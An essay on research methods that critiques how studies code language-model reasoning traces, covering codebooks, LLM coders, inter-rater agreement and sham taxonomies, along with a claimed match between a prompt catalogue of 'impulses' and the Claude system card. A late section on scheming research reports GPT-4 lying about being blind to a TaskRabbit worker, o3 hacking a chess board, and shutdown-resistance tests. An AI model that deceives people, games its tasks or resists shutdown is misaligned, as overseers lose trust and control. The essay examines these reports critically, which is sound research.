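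Loren and Jean Chapman (1967), in *Genesis of Popular but Erroneous Psychodiagnostic Observations*, showed 45 drawings to 108 students with no training in the test. Each drawing came with two of six statements about the man who had supposedly drawn it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or that he worried about his intelligence. The Chapmans paired the statements with the drawings so that the man's problems were unrelated to any feature of the drawings. The students still reported much the same signs as practising clinicians, including odd eyes for suspicion and a large head for worries about intelligence.

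The Chapmans called this illusory correlation, which means reporting a connection that is actually absent, weaker or reversed. The students tended to find the signs that people most readily associate with each problem, such as eyes with suspicion. In a further experiment, the Chapmans arranged the drawings so that the expected signs went with the absence of the problem, and students still reported the usual connections, though less often. In a later study with inkblots, students also missed signs that did go with a trait, because the words for the sign and the trait weren't associated.

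The researcher can go wrong in more ways than these students could. They only judged how often two things occurred together, while she also decides what counts as an example of each category.

### From the codebook to the tally

A codebook defines a set of categories and tells coders how to apply them. If the researcher writes one from her theory, it will list her six kinds of reasoning, and her coder must give every sentence one of those six labels. Some sentences clearly fit a category, and the coder gives the others whichever label seems nearest. When the researcher counts the labels, she finds that every category has examples and no text is left over, which looks like confirmation of her theory.

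For example, in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label the long chains of reasoning that reasoning models write before they answer. It had six labels to choose from: initializing, deduction, adding knowledge, example testing, uncertainty estimation and backtracking. In one chain, a model is calculating the probability of drawing exactly two hearts. Halfway through, it writes "Let me calculate that:", which GPT-4o labels "initializing". The codebook defines this label as rephrasing the task and stating initial thoughts. That poorly describes a step in the middle of a calculation, but none of the other five labels is obviously better.

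A few such choices do little harm, but they can add up. Suppose 600 of 1,000 sentences clearly fit the researcher's categories and 400 fit none of them. If her coder has to put all 1,000 in a category, she will report that the taxonomy covers everything the model wrote. And if 20 of the 400 are slightly closer to "appeal to authority" than to any other category, that category will have 20 examples even if the model never appealed to an authority.

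### Schoenfeld's episodes in language models

The most ambitious attempt to find a theory of human reasoning in the text of reasoning models uses the work of Alan Schoenfeld, who studies how people learn mathematics. He analysed hundreds of hours of recordings of students and mathematicians talking aloud as they solved problems. In 1985 he proposed that such work consists of episodes in which people read the problem, analyse it, plan, implement the plan, explore and verify. A later seventh category, monitor, covers remarks in which people track their own progress. Schoenfeld thought that success depended both on how much mathematics people knew and on how well they managed that knowledge, for instance in deciding when to change course.

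*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) added an eighth category, "answer", for sentences that state a solution. The researchers gave 100 olympiad-level problems to 15 models, which produced 410,991 sentences. People labelled the responses to nine of the problems. Li and colleagues then tested four language models on the labelling task, chose GPT-5 because its labels agreed best with the human ones, and had it label all the sentences.

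They found that the episodes followed a regular course, which they call a "cognitive heartbeat". Reading, analysing and planning were most common early on, implementing peaked in the middle, and verifying became steadily more common towards the end. They also found large differences between models. Qwen3-32B's text was 11.6% exploration and 36.9% implementation in reasoning mode, compared with 1.0% and 65.8% with reasoning turned off.

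Li and colleagues describe Schoenfeld's theory as a lens for viewing the models and do not claim to have proved it. But a reader could easily take their findings as confirmation of the theory, so it matters how much of the results came from the instructions to the coder.

The guidebook for coders opens by telling them that the models' thinking "can be well-aligned with the episodes in the theory". It then gives keywords for each category, and most of those for explore begin with "maybe" or "perhaps". Li and colleagues later list the words most typical of each category and take the distinct vocabularies as a sign that the categories capture meaningful differences in behaviour. But "maybe" is among the typical words for explore, so at least for this word, the result partly reflects their own keyword list.

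Part of the heartbeat was also in the guidebook, which describes reading as usually the initial phase and answers as often coming at the end. GPT-5 was also given the whole response and its own labels for earlier sentences, which showed roughly where each sentence fell in the solution. The peak of implementation in the middle and the steady rise of verification are better evidence, because the definitions do not mention them. Even so, any coder who knows how people do mathematics would expect checking near the end.

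The guidebook also makes it hard for any sentence to count against the theory. It describes "monitor" as the label for comments that "don't fit neatly into the other problem-solving stages", and the prompt has no option for a sentence that fits none of the labels. All 410,991 sentences would have received one of the eight labels whatever the models had written.

The difference between Qwen3's two modes is more convincing. GPT-5 used the same guidebook for both, so a general tendency to see exploration should have raised both figures. The text itself must differ between the modes, but we can't tell from the labels whether the difference is in how the model searches for a solution or mainly in how often it writes "maybe".

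### What the coder is allowed to answer

Venhoff and colleagues also tell GPT-4o in their prompt to use only the six labels, although they let it leave out a "tail" with no annotation. They do not claim that their list is complete, and they report that GPT-4o sometimes labelled patterns that were absent and missed others that were present.

Their prompt carries another risk, because it asks the coder to copy out the text with labels inserted. They print a model's answer to a riddle about what has cities but no houses, followed by a labelled version with three sentences that are missing from the original, including a suggestion that the river might be a dry riverbed. Two of these sentences are labelled "example-testing" and one "uncertainty-estimation". This may be a slip in preparing the paper, but a language model can change text as it copies, and might do so to suit the labels. It would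 be safer to number the sentences and have the coder refer to them by number, as Li and colleagues did.

In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) had their coder label sentences one by one and let it write "[Not in Taxonomy]" for behaviour that the list did not describe. This option makes the share of text that a taxonomy covers informative. If the six-category researcher's coder had this option and still put 95% of the sentences into her categories, she would have learned that her definitions are broad enough to cover most of the text. If it left 40% of them out, her theory would have missed a lot.

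But a coder who can refuse may rarely do so, especially if the rest of the prompt is about the categories. The researcher can check by planting sentences that clearly belong to none of them, such as lines from a bus timetable. If the coder labels those lines as deduction, the refusal option isn't working.

Open coding goes further by starting with no list. The coders read the text, describe what they see in short phrases of their own, and then group the phrases into categories. Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, which looked at five models writing Python programs. Two people with more than five years of programming experience independently described 725 reasoning traces and then grouped their descriptions. They applied the categories to 425 new traces and labelled any they could not classify "Pending".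 A third person helped them decide how to handle the pending traces, and they added one category, style check, as a result, bringing the total to 15 categories in four phases.

This is a much better test of coverage than a forced choice, because the coders could have found that the new traces needed many more categories. They found that the traces needed only one more.

Still, experienced programmers read code with expectations. Halim and colleagues' phases begin with gathering requirements and planning a solution, much as in a textbook on software development. They conclude that the models generally follow a human-like coding workflow, and they call the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-7B "waterfall-like", after a method of managing software projects in fixed stages. These descriptions may be accurate, but two novelists or two chess players, who weren't consulted, might have grouped the same traces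 differently.

### Categories that a language model proposes

A researcher who distrusts her own expectations might ask a language model to find the categories. Chen and colleagues recommend something like this because they worry that researchers' own lists bias the analysis towards their theories. In their method, a language model compares the reasoning of two other models on the same question and describes the differences. It then looks for these differences in more reasoning traces, and a simple statistical classifier uses them to predict which model wrote each trace. When the classifier makes a mistake, the language model proposes more categories.

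The method found behaviours that a theorist would probably have missed. Seed-Coder, a model trained to reason about programming, wrote Python functions to solve 20% of a set of mathematics problems that did not call for code. Phi-4-reasoning-plus kept checking that its answer was in the required format. Some Qwen3 models "visualized" molecules by writing out their structural formulas, although they can process only text.

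The list begins empty, but the instructions give the language model four examples of reasoning behaviour: verification, backtracking, backward chaining and sub-goal setting. These are the four categories of an earlier taxonomy by Gandhi and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues use as a rival to their own. The prompt includes an instruction to treat the examples only as guidelines. Even so, if the method then produced a category for verification, we could not call that an independent discovery.

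Chen and colleagues also ran the method five times with different random seeds to see whether it would give the same list. They grouped the resulting 93 categories into 17 clusters, and most clusters contained categories from at least four of the five runs. This suggests that the list doesn't depend much on the random seed. But every run used the same language model, Llama 3.3, and the same prompt, so any bias in the model would have influenced all five.

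A more open prompt reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to identify the types of steps in 100 reasoning traces and suggest labels, without giving it examples. It suggested 162 different labels for one model's steps and 179 for another's. The researchers then merged these by hand into 13 types, such as verification, exploration and definition recall. They note that these types overlap with four published taxonomies, including one by Venhoff and colleagues.

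GPT-4o mini is unlikely to have been trained on those taxonomies, because OpenAI released it in 2024 and the papers came out later. But its training data surely included a great deal about how people solve problems. George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945) divides the work into understanding the problem, planning, carrying out the plan and looking back, and teachers have repeated its advice ever since. The researchers who wrote the published taxonomies know this tradition too. The overlap could therefore come from the *coder's* training data, even if the model whose reasoning it labelled was never trained on any of this material.

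People also made many of the decisions. In the merging examples that Belkhiter and colleagues print, "Confirmation" goes under verification for one model and self-talk for the other. "Plan of Action" also goes under self-talk, although Schoenfeld has a category for planning. These choices may be sensible, but someone else could have made a different taxonomy from the same 341 labels.

### What agreement between coders shows

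Researchers usually defend their coding by showing that different coders agree. Simple percentages can mislead here, because coders who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two coders read 100 sentences and mark those that contain an analogy. They both say yes to 20 and no to 60, and they disagree about the other 20, with each saying yes to 10. The observed agreement is 0.8. Each coder says yes 30% of the time, so by chance they would both say yes to 9% of the sentences (0.3 × 0.3) and both say no to 49% (0.7 × 0.7). The chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

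Halim and colleagues' two programmers agreed with each other on the new traces with a kappa of 0.71, and GPT-5 agreed with the human labels in Li and colleagues' study with a kappa of 0.83. These are good results by the usual standards, but they measure how reliable the coding is, not whether the categories correspond to anything in the model.

Suppose a researcher invents a kind of reasoning called "outward thinking" and defines it as any sentence that begins with a vowel. Two careful coders will agree about every sentence, so their kappa will be 1, but they won't have discovered a way of reasoning.

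If a guidebook says that "maybe" indicates exploration, coders can agree just by looking for that word. GPT-5 and the people who labelled the sentences by hand used the same guidebook, so part of their agreement may come from its keywords. Several LLM judges can likewise agree because of what they have all read.

Coders with similarly high kappas can still differ widely in how often they use a label. When Li and colleagues compared candidate coders on hand-labelled sentences, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 agreed with the human coders almost equally well, with kappas of 0.829 and 0.827. But GPT-5 used the label "verify" 1,249 times and GPT-4.1 used it only 855 times, compared with 1,148 times for the human coders. A researcher measuring how often models check their work would have got a count 46% higher from GPT-5 than from GPT-4.1, and could not have used kappa to choose between them.

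### Names, definitions and the size of categories

A coder might also ignore the definitions and go by the names. For example, a language model could apply the label "explore" using the word's ordinary meaning instead of the researcher's definition. The labels would then reflect that ordinary meaning rather than her theory.

In *Codebook LLMs* (2024), Andrew Halterman and Katherine Keith tested whether language models follow the definitions in codebooks that political scientists had written for news reports and party manifestos. In one test they replaced the category names with generic ones, and in another they swapped the names so that each appeared above a different category's definition. A coder who follows definitions should cope with both changes. The models had trouble following the codebooks and seemed to rely partly on what the names suggested. They were fairly small open models,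 and current ones may do much better, but a researcher can easily run the same tests on her own coder.

She would replace each of the six category names with a number, such as "category 2" for "analogy", and keep the definitions. If the coder gives different labels to many sentences, the names were influencing it. She should test the keyword lists separately, because a coder that no longer sees the word "explore" can still search for "maybe". She could also give the coder the names without the definitions. If the labels hardly change, her definitions have little effect on the coding, and she has mostly measured what people already mean by the names.

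She also has to decide how fine the categories should be. Li and colleagues use eight and contrast their list with Kargupta and colleagues' list of 28. Coders agree more easily on broad categories. In Li and colleagues' study, 240 of GPT-5's 1,066 disagreements with people were about whether a sentence was analysis or implementation, so merging these two categories would remove more than a fifth of the disagreements.

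But merging categories can also hide what the researcher wanted to know. Together, analysis and implementation fall from 79% of Qwen3-32B's text with reasoning turned off to 62% in reasoning mode. Analysis alone doubles, from 13% to 26%, while implementation falls by almost half. Someone who saw only the merged category would miss the increase in analysis.

No number of categories is right for every purpose. The researcher should choose the number on one set of transcripts, using a standard she states in advance, such as the finest division on which her coders reach a certain kappa. She should then use that number on new transcripts and report whether her main conclusion survives when she splits or merges categories. If the six kinds of reasoning appear only at one level of detail, they may just be a convenient way to divide the text.

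### Keeping the coder in the dark

In blind coding, the coders do not know what the researcher hopes to find. Chen and colleagues replaced the models' names with code names, so Phi-4-reasoning-plus became "Omelet". This stopped the coder from relying on what it had read about each model or guessing from a name like "Seed-Coder" that the model would write programs.

Hiding the theory is harder, because a coder has to know the categories to apply them. The researcher can at least leave out any statement that the theory fits. She can also divide the work between two groups of readers. The first sorts the model's sentences into piles without seeing her list and describes each pile in a few words. The second, which has seen neither the transcripts nor the theory, gets these descriptions, along with her six definitions and some decoy definitions, and decides which descriptions fit which definitions.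 If the piles match her definitions much better than the decoys, her own reading can't explain the match.

If she wants to claim that the categories follow a certain order, she should also hide each sentence's position in the transcript from the coders. A coder who knows that a sentence is the last one will tend to call it a conclusion. Coders do need some context, so she could show them the two sentences before and after each one instead of the whole response. If Li and colleagues' heartbeat appeared under these conditions, it would be much stronger evidence that models go through such phases.

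### Sham and rival taxonomies

If blind coders still find the six categories almost everywhere, they might have found any other six just as easily. The researcher can test this by giving them a sham taxonomy, a plausible set of categories she has invented. The sham should also have six categories, with definitions of about the same length and similar examples. The coders should not know which taxonomy is real, and she should apply the same standard for a match to both.

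It is easy to write a bad sham, one that roughly copies the real theory. She might propose that models think like gardeners, who sow ideas, grow them, prune them and harvest the result. Coders would probably find all four steps in any piece of mathematics, and even in that order. But harvesting is another word for stating an answer, and pruning is close to verifying, so the gardening theory would do well because it is a rough copy of Schoenfeld's. To catch such copies, she should check how often sentences that share a real label also share a sham label. A good sham cuts across the real categories, for instance by sorting sentences according to whether they refer to earlier text, deal with a particular case, address a reader or compare quantities.

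The results would also let her replace a guess in her earlier calculation, where she assumed that her steered reading would produce a match with probability 0.8 if her theory was false. If she writes ten shams and seven meet her standard for a match, she can use roughly 0.7 instead. If none do, steered reading is a much weaker explanation for a match than she assumed.

Belkhiter and colleagues ran a similar check that shows much less. They trained small classifiers to predict GPT-4o mini's labels for verification, exploration and self-talk from the text. The classifiers did well, but when the researchers shuffled the labels at random among the steps, the classifiers could hardly find any of the steps that now carried a label. They conclude that their taxonomy captures meaningful distinctions, but shuffling destroys every connection between labels and text, so a taxonomy passes this test if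 its labels depend on the text in any learnable way. Outward thinking would pass easily, because a classifier can learn to recognise sentences that begin with a vowel.

A rival taxonomy is a set of categories that other people seriously defend. When the model in the riddle writes "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities", GPT-4o labels it backtracking, following Venhoff and colleagues. Li and colleagues' guidebook lists "Wait, but maybe..." as a sign of exploration. Someone could label the entire answer with either taxonomy, so a complete set of labels is no reason to prefer one. To choose between them, we need a task on which one could do better than the other.

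Chen and colleagues set up such a contest between their own categories and those of Gandhi and colleagues, using each taxonomy to guess whether a trace came from Qwen3-32B or a smaller related model. Guesses based on their own categories were right more often, by 11.7% on average, although the two taxonomies did about equally well on one set of mathematics problems when the smaller model was not too small. They scored the guesses on traces they had not used to build the categories, which guards against overfitting.

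The comparison was still somewhat unfair to the older list, which has four categories, while Chen and colleagues' method produced about 18 per run in their stability test. Their method also kept adding categories when it failed to tell two models apart, whereas Gandhi and colleagues wanted to explain why some models benefit more than others from further training. A fairer comparison would use a task that neither taxonomy was designed for.

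### Predicting something outside the coding

The labels should also help predict something that doesn't depend on the coder. The correctness of an answer is a good choice because it can be checked without reading the reasoning.

Li and colleagues tried this with 500 traces from five reasoning models. They fitted a statistical model that estimates the chance of a correct answer from the length of the trace, the share of each episode and how often each episode follows another. A large share of exploration lowered the estimated chance most. Exploration followed by monitoring raised it most, while exploration followed directly by verification lowered it. They suggest that models do better when they take stock after exploring, and worse when they start checking before they have settled on an idea.

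This pattern is interesting, and nothing in the guidebook required it. But Li and colleagues report only the weight of each feature, not how well the features together predict whether new answers are correct. With more than 70 features and 500 traces, some of the weights may be due to chance. Hard problems also make models explore more and fail more often, so exploration could correlate with wrong answers without causing them. Schoenfeld's categories would have to predict whether new answers are correct better than problem difficulty, response length and a simple count of the word "maybe" to show that they add something.

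Belkhiter and colleagues made such a comparison. After every step of a model's reasoning, they made the model state its current best answer, and recorded when it was first correct. On average, this happened within the first third of the steps. The models often restated the problem and recalled definitions before that point, and mostly verified and drew conclusions after it. Since the forced answers do not depend on the labels, this result links the categories to something outside them.

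Part of it may be timing, because people and models both restate a problem near the beginning, whether or not they have solved it. Belkhiter and colleagues used the change in labels to decide when to stop a model early and save computing time. This worked about as well as cutting the model off after a fixed amount of text. Where the fixed limit did better, its accuracy was at most 2 to 4% higher. Their method is practical because users don't need to know in advance how long a model usually takes. But the result is only modest evidence that the categories reveal what the model is doing, since measuring the length of the text was about as useful for deciding when to stop.

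Predictions can also be circular when a category contains a judgement of quality. Chen and colleagues found that "inconsistent application of scientific principles" was more common in the wrong answers of a small Qwen3 model. A coder who notices a mistake in physics will naturally choose that label, and a mistake in physics usually leads to a wrong answer. The label then predicts failure because the coder has already partly judged whether the work is correct. Verifying whether a method applies, which was associated with correct answers, is less open to this objection because a model can check its method and still be wrong.

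They then had smaller Qwen3 models summarise their own reasoning as a list of steps, add or remove steps according to which categories had been associated with correct answers, and expand the list into a full chain again. Three of the four models improved by 3.3 to 5.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and also did better than when they expanded the same summaries without the edits. The fourth, Qwen3-1.7B, did worse than with its original reasoning, apparently because summarising had already damaged that reasoning.

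This result is the hardest to explain by steered reading, because the answer key is the same whoever reads the reasoning. But the edits also gave the models another chance to think about the question, which could also explain the improvement. A good test would be to have the same models edit their summaries according to a sham taxonomy. If adding "steps that compare quantities" helped as much as adding "steps that check the method", the improvement would have come from the extra thinking and not from the categories.

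## Loose matching and selective reporting

Even careful coders will find matches by luck if a theory gives them enough chances. Suppose a theorist has a catalogue of 80 labels for what goes on inside language models, and she searches it for one that fits a laboratory's new finding about a model. She is fairly strict, so each label has only a 2% chance of seeming to fit if her theory is false. The chance that none of the 80 labels seems to fit is then 0.98⁸⁰, or about 20%, so she will find at least one match about 80% of the time. If the laboratory reports three findings, she will find matches for all three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

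These figures assume that the labels fit independently of one another and that the three findings are matched independently too. Neither assumption is quite right. If the 80 labels are really 20 ideas with four names each, there are only 20 chances of a match, and the probability of matching one finding drops to 33%. A theorist who stretches a label to fit the first finding will also probably do the same for the next two. If the three findings always matched or failed to match together, all three would match 80% of the time instead of 51%.

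How strictly she judges a match makes a bigger difference. If each label has a 0.5% chance of fitting a finding, one finding will match some label 33% of the time, and three findings will all match 4% of the time. At 5% per label, the figures are 98% and 95%. Few theorists could say whether their own rate is closer to 0.5% or 5%.

She can also choose which findings to write about. Suppose she is strict enough for the 0.5% figure, and the laboratory's report contains ten findings. There is about a 69% chance that at least three of them match something. If her paper describes only the three that matched, a reader will think the relevant figure is 4%.

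The six-category researcher has the same problem when she looks for examples. Suppose appeals to authority occur in 0.5% of transcripts, independently of one another. If she reads 1,000 transcripts, her chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Readers who see only that example can't tell whether the model appeals to authority in 0.5% of transcripts or in half of them.

### A catalogue of impulses

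One public claim about Claude models has this structure. Floren Munteanu designed the Claude Collaboration Platform (CCP), a set of prompts and stored notes he uses to ask Claude to observe pressures on its own thinking. It borrows from acceptance and commitment therapy, in which people learn to notice a thought without acting on it. Its catalogue names more than eighty of these pressures, called impulses. In *Convergent Evidence for AI Internal States* (Munteanu, 2026), he argues that Anthropic's research has independently found what the catalogue describes, and says this "is the definition of convergent validity".

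The research comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks published in February 2026. The card describes "answer thrashing", in which the model's reasoning swings between two answers. In one example, the model works out that a triangle's area is 24 but keeps writing 48, and concludes that "a demon has possessed me". The researchers examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of content. A feature for panic and anxiety was active in cases of answer thrashing. A feature for self-deprecating admissions of error was active in many of them, and a frustration feature in some.

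Munteanu matches the catalogue to the card like this:

| Impulse | What the catalogue means by it | Finding in the system card |
|---|---|---|
| Nullity anxiety | Doubt that the model's own experience is real | Panic and anxiety feature |
| Deference compulsion and servitude compulsion | Yielding to the user's expertise; thinking only of what the user needs | Answer thrashing |
| Impostor anxiety | Taking struggle as proof that an experience is fake | Feature for self-deprecating admissions of error |

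The first match depends mostly on the word "anxiety". Munteanu concedes that nullity anxiety is about existential doubt, while the panic feature was active during mathematics problems. He replies that the two describe the same phenomenon at different levels. But if the content doesn't have to agree, many other labels would have matched just as well. Axivo's *Framework Initialization*, the prompt that starts each CCP session, lists 26 impulses for the model to deal with first in the version that a public registry stored in May 2026. Ten have "anxiety" in their names, including anxiety about following procedures and anxiety about sharing feelings with the user.

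The second match leaves out the cause of answer thrashing. Anthropic reports that it often happened when a training problem was labelled with the wrong answer. In the triangle example, training had mistakenly given the model a higher reward for 48, and the researchers traced its answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. Munteanu is right that trained pressure overrode correct reasoning. But his catalogue defines both impulses by the model's attitude to a user, and no user had suggested 48. Anthropic also did not see this kind of distress in ordinary pilot use, where the model had users to defer to.

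Elsewhere in the same paper, Munteanu says the catalogue had captured answer thrashing as "execution compulsion" combined with "validation anxiety". That makes four candidate impulses for one finding. It also suggests that a pair of impulses can count as a match, and a catalogue of 80 impulses contains 3,160 pairs.

The third match pairs a belief that one's experience is fraudulent with a feature that usually responds to misspeaking or mistyping. Munteanu also lists frustration among the phenomena that CCP had already named, but the table has no row for it. *ACT Principles Integrated in AI Cognition*, a companion paper, reports that CCP's separate catalogue of feelings includes frustration. That would be the closest match, but almost any list of feelings includes frustration.

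Matches are also easy to find for results that Anthropic did not report. If the card had described a feature for haste, that feature would have matched CCP's "efficiency compulsion", the pressure to move fast. A feature for showing off would have matched "omniscience theater", the pressure to appear knowledgeable.

### What the model had read

CCP's other evidence is the model's own reports, which come from sessions where the catalogue is in the model's prompt. We have seen how easily a model repeats words from its prompt. Axivo's start-up prompt also supplies the expected result. It instructs the model to go through the catalogue and ask of each impulse, "Am I experiencing this impulse RIGHT NOW?" It gives 50 to 70 as the expected number of impulses at the start of a session and describes this as honest reporting.

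The prompt also explains other results. It classes an inclination to report fewer impulses as an impulse itself, called "impulse theater". It calls the feeling of having checked enough "completion theater" and tells the model to continue. If the model finds no impulses late in a session, the prompt says the framework is working. Under these rules, a high count supports the theory, and a low count either supports it too or is treated as a sign of another impulse.

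Diary entries the models wrote for CCP suggest that similar instructions were in use before the system card came out. In Axivo's *The One Who Unlocked Us* (2025), a Claude instance (the model as it runs in one session) recalls a warning that the feeling of having "done enough" was a signal to continue. It kept going and listed 57 impulses, half of them after that feeling arrived. In Axivo's *Taking the Whole Thing In* (2025), another instance reports 47 and explains why it found more than the 19 an earlier instance had counted. A model that was only following its instructions would produce the same reports.

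### Thirty-two independent entries

Munteanu's other main evidence is a count of diary entries. Nullity anxiety appears in 32 "independent" entries, servitude compulsion in 26 and deference compulsion in 19. He says this has "the statistical properties of cross-session replication".

The entries are independent in the sense that the model does not remember earlier sessions. But instances that start from the same prompt will use the same names, so 32 mentions of nullity anxiety are much weaker evidence than 32 descriptions from models that had never seen the term.

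The instances could also read one another's work. Axivo's *Reflections System* explains how to have Claude read earlier entries, and some instances did so before writing their own. In the entry list of Axivo's *Reflections* (2025), one instance introduces itself as "the one who read the earlier entry about absorption" and then reports something very similar. The companion paper quotes another instance that had read 30 entries from November.

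Users can also influence what an instance reports. Axivo advises them that an instance's first draft will feel complete but isn't, and suggests telling the instance that it is holding back and asking for the "hidden gems" it has left out. An instance with nothing to add would be under some pressure to produce something.

Even if the entries were independent, we couldn't tell from Munteanu's count of 32 how common nullity anxiety was, because he doesn't give the total number of entries in which it could have appeared. The archive has 39 entries for 2025, and his count runs to March 2026. If the total were 40, 32 would be 80% of the entries, but if it were 160, 32 would be only 20%.

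His paper has another example of a missing denominator. Three instances that were free to do anything turned to bioluminescence, the light some living things produce, and he argues that they saw themselves in it. He acknowledges that the topic might simply be prominent in their training data, but thinks this can't explain why all three saw themselves in it. We would need to know how many instances had the same freedom and chose something else. Twenty sessions contain 1,140 possible groups of three. If each session picked one of 50 themes at random, we would expect an average of about 0.46 groups to share a theme, and more if models choose some themes more often than others.

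The theme is also quite loose. The first of the three sessions included searches for jellyfish, but also for the aurora, galaxies, city lights, a hummingbird, a sunset on Mars and a newborn baby, none of which is bioluminescent.

### The best case for the claim

Munteanu has some good points. The diary entries from December 2025 already use the terms servitude compulsion and impostor anxiety, and Axivo's *The Gap We Found Together* (2026) uses nullity anxiety in an entry from January. He therefore can't have taken these names from the February system card, and the match meets Worrall's condition of use-novelty. The two methods are also very different, since one involves asking a model about itself and the other involves examining the internal activity of a newer model.

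*ACT Principles Integrated in AI Cognition* also describes two sessions, one with Claude and one with Google's Gemini, in which nobody loaded the catalogue. Both models described a pressure to hedge, and Gemini compared its training to a superego before anyone had taught it the framework's technique. The catalogue can't have been the source of these descriptions, but they could still have come from the questions or from psychology in the models' training data. They are also about hedging, which isn't in the system card's findings about answer thrashing.

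Munteanu admits that his table implies a closer fit than the evidence supports, and he proposes a better test. Researchers could look for features that are active under the conditions that CCP describes, such as a deference feature that activates when a user mentions their credentials. Predicting such a feature would be much riskier, because the feature might be missing or might respond just as strongly to users without credentials.

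For now, the system card supports the modest claim that Claude Opus 4.6 has internal features related to panic, self-criticism and frustration, and that they can be active when its reasoning goes wrong. We would expect that of a model trained on human writing, whether or not CCP's catalogue is good.

### Apes who seemed to talk

The ape-language researchers whom Summerfield and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute describe also had a large number of observations to choose from.

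Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs, and Koko, a gorilla, learned more than 1,000. The Gardners raised Washoe like a child. Francine Patterson called herself Koko's mother, and in 1978 she declared that language was "no longer the exclusive domain of man". Colleagues accused Patterson of reading too much into Koko's signs and picking the best anecdotes for the press.

When Washoe signed "water bird", she may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because she could see both. One way to decide would be to count how often she combined signs that suited nothing around her. Suppose a chimpanzee signed pairs at random, and one pair in 200 looked clever. By the same arithmetic as for the transcripts, 1,000 pairs would almost certainly include a clever one, and observers who wrote down only the impressive moments would have recorded it and left out the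 rest.

Herb Terrace's complete recordings of Nim supplied the missing counts. They also let him test a null hypothesis, a duller explanation that the evidence has to rule out. In this case, it was that Nim had learned no grammar, only that a flurry of signs for food or tickles would bring the reward sooner. Grammatical sentences would have been evidence against this, but Nim produced long, repetitive strings of signs, as the null hypothesis predicted. After Terrace published his results in 1979, funding for the field collapsed.

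In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to answer sums by tapping his hoof, but his trainer, like Nim's trainers, was unknowingly giving him a small cue. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered this partly by having people ask Hans questions they could not answer themselves, which Hans usually got wrong. In a CCP session, someone who had never seen the catalogue could similarly interview a model that had never seen it either, and a third person could then check whether the model had described any of the impulses.

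### From apes to scheming models

Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 reported that the model had tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and had claimed to be blind. Newspapers repeated the story, but fewer people mentioned that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had operated the website because the model could not browse. Without the full transcript, outsiders cannot tell how much more help the model had.

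Another study reported that models cheat at chess by hacking the game. OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence. But the study also defined unexpected moves as hacks, because they might be attempts to confuse the opponent. An unexpected move might equally be a bad move, so a weak player would look like a cheat under this definition.

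They suggest a simple control for experiments in which a model receives conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut down. Researchers could give the model an equally contradictory but harmless task, for instance by telling it to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. If it wavers in the same way, its behaviour in the first experiment may have had little to do with resisting shutdown.

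A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised papers accepted much of this and agreed that controls are essential for claims about how likely a model is to misbehave, but thought that a single example is sometimes enough. If a model does something too sophisticated to have happened by accident, one clear case shows that it has the ability. One violation also disproves a claim that a model always follows its rules. The researcher also objected that the scenario in an experiment designed to find such violations had been openly described as artificial.

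They disagreed most about the words used to describe models. Summerfield and colleagues object to saying that a model is "pretending" or "willing" to do something, because it can play many roles, as an actor does. The researcher replied that playing roles is a reason to use such words, since we naturally describe a character by what it believes and wants, and people who use an assistant mostly meet one character.

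Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to possible dangers, but they want to know how often the behaviour recurs. If a tennis player calls a good serve out, he may be cheating or may have misjudged it. To find out, we would have to watch more of his calls.

The evidence a theorist needs depends on her claim. One good transcript is enough to show that models can appeal to authority. Showing that six processes account for most of their reasoning takes more than one, because we can't tell from a single example how much the six leave out.

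### Forking paths

A researcher who carries out only one analysis, in good faith, can still have many chances of success, because she would have carried out a different analysis if the data had been different. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken make this point in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013). It also applies to a theorist who did not search through hundreds of possible matches, but simply read the system card, saw a resemblance and wrote it down.

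The calculation at the start of this section depends on how many labels Munteanu would have accepted, even if he never thought about most of them. He need not have tried all eighty impulses on the panic feature. A feature for haste would have led him to efficiency compulsion instead, and that is enough for the calculation to apply.

Researchers who use language models as coders have more of these choices, because they can pick the model and word the prompt. In the last section, GPT-5 found 46% more verification in the same sentences than GPT-4.1 did. Suppose a researcher can choose among five models and four prompts, and each of the 20 combinations has a 5% chance of giving a false positive. If the combinations were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64%. The true figure is lower because the combinations all label the same text and so are not independent, but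 it is still likely to be well above 5%.

Joachim Baumann and colleagues measured how much such choices matter in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025). They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Even with the best models, about a third of the hypotheses led to a wrong conclusion, and with small models about half did. The models produced effects that were absent from the human labels, and missed or reversed effects that were present. Researchers would make these errors unintentionally, but one who wanted a particular result could often get it by trying a few models and rewording the prompt.

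### Fixing the rule and counting the misses

The theorist can remove many of these choices by writing down her matching rule before she looks at the findings. She should specify which label goes with which kind of feature, when the feature should be active, and what would count as a failure, rather than require only that the label and the feature be related. For deference compulsion, she might require a feature that is at least twice as active when the user claims to be an expert as when the same user asks the same question without the claim. She should also finalize the catalogue in advance, because each label she adds later is another chance to match.

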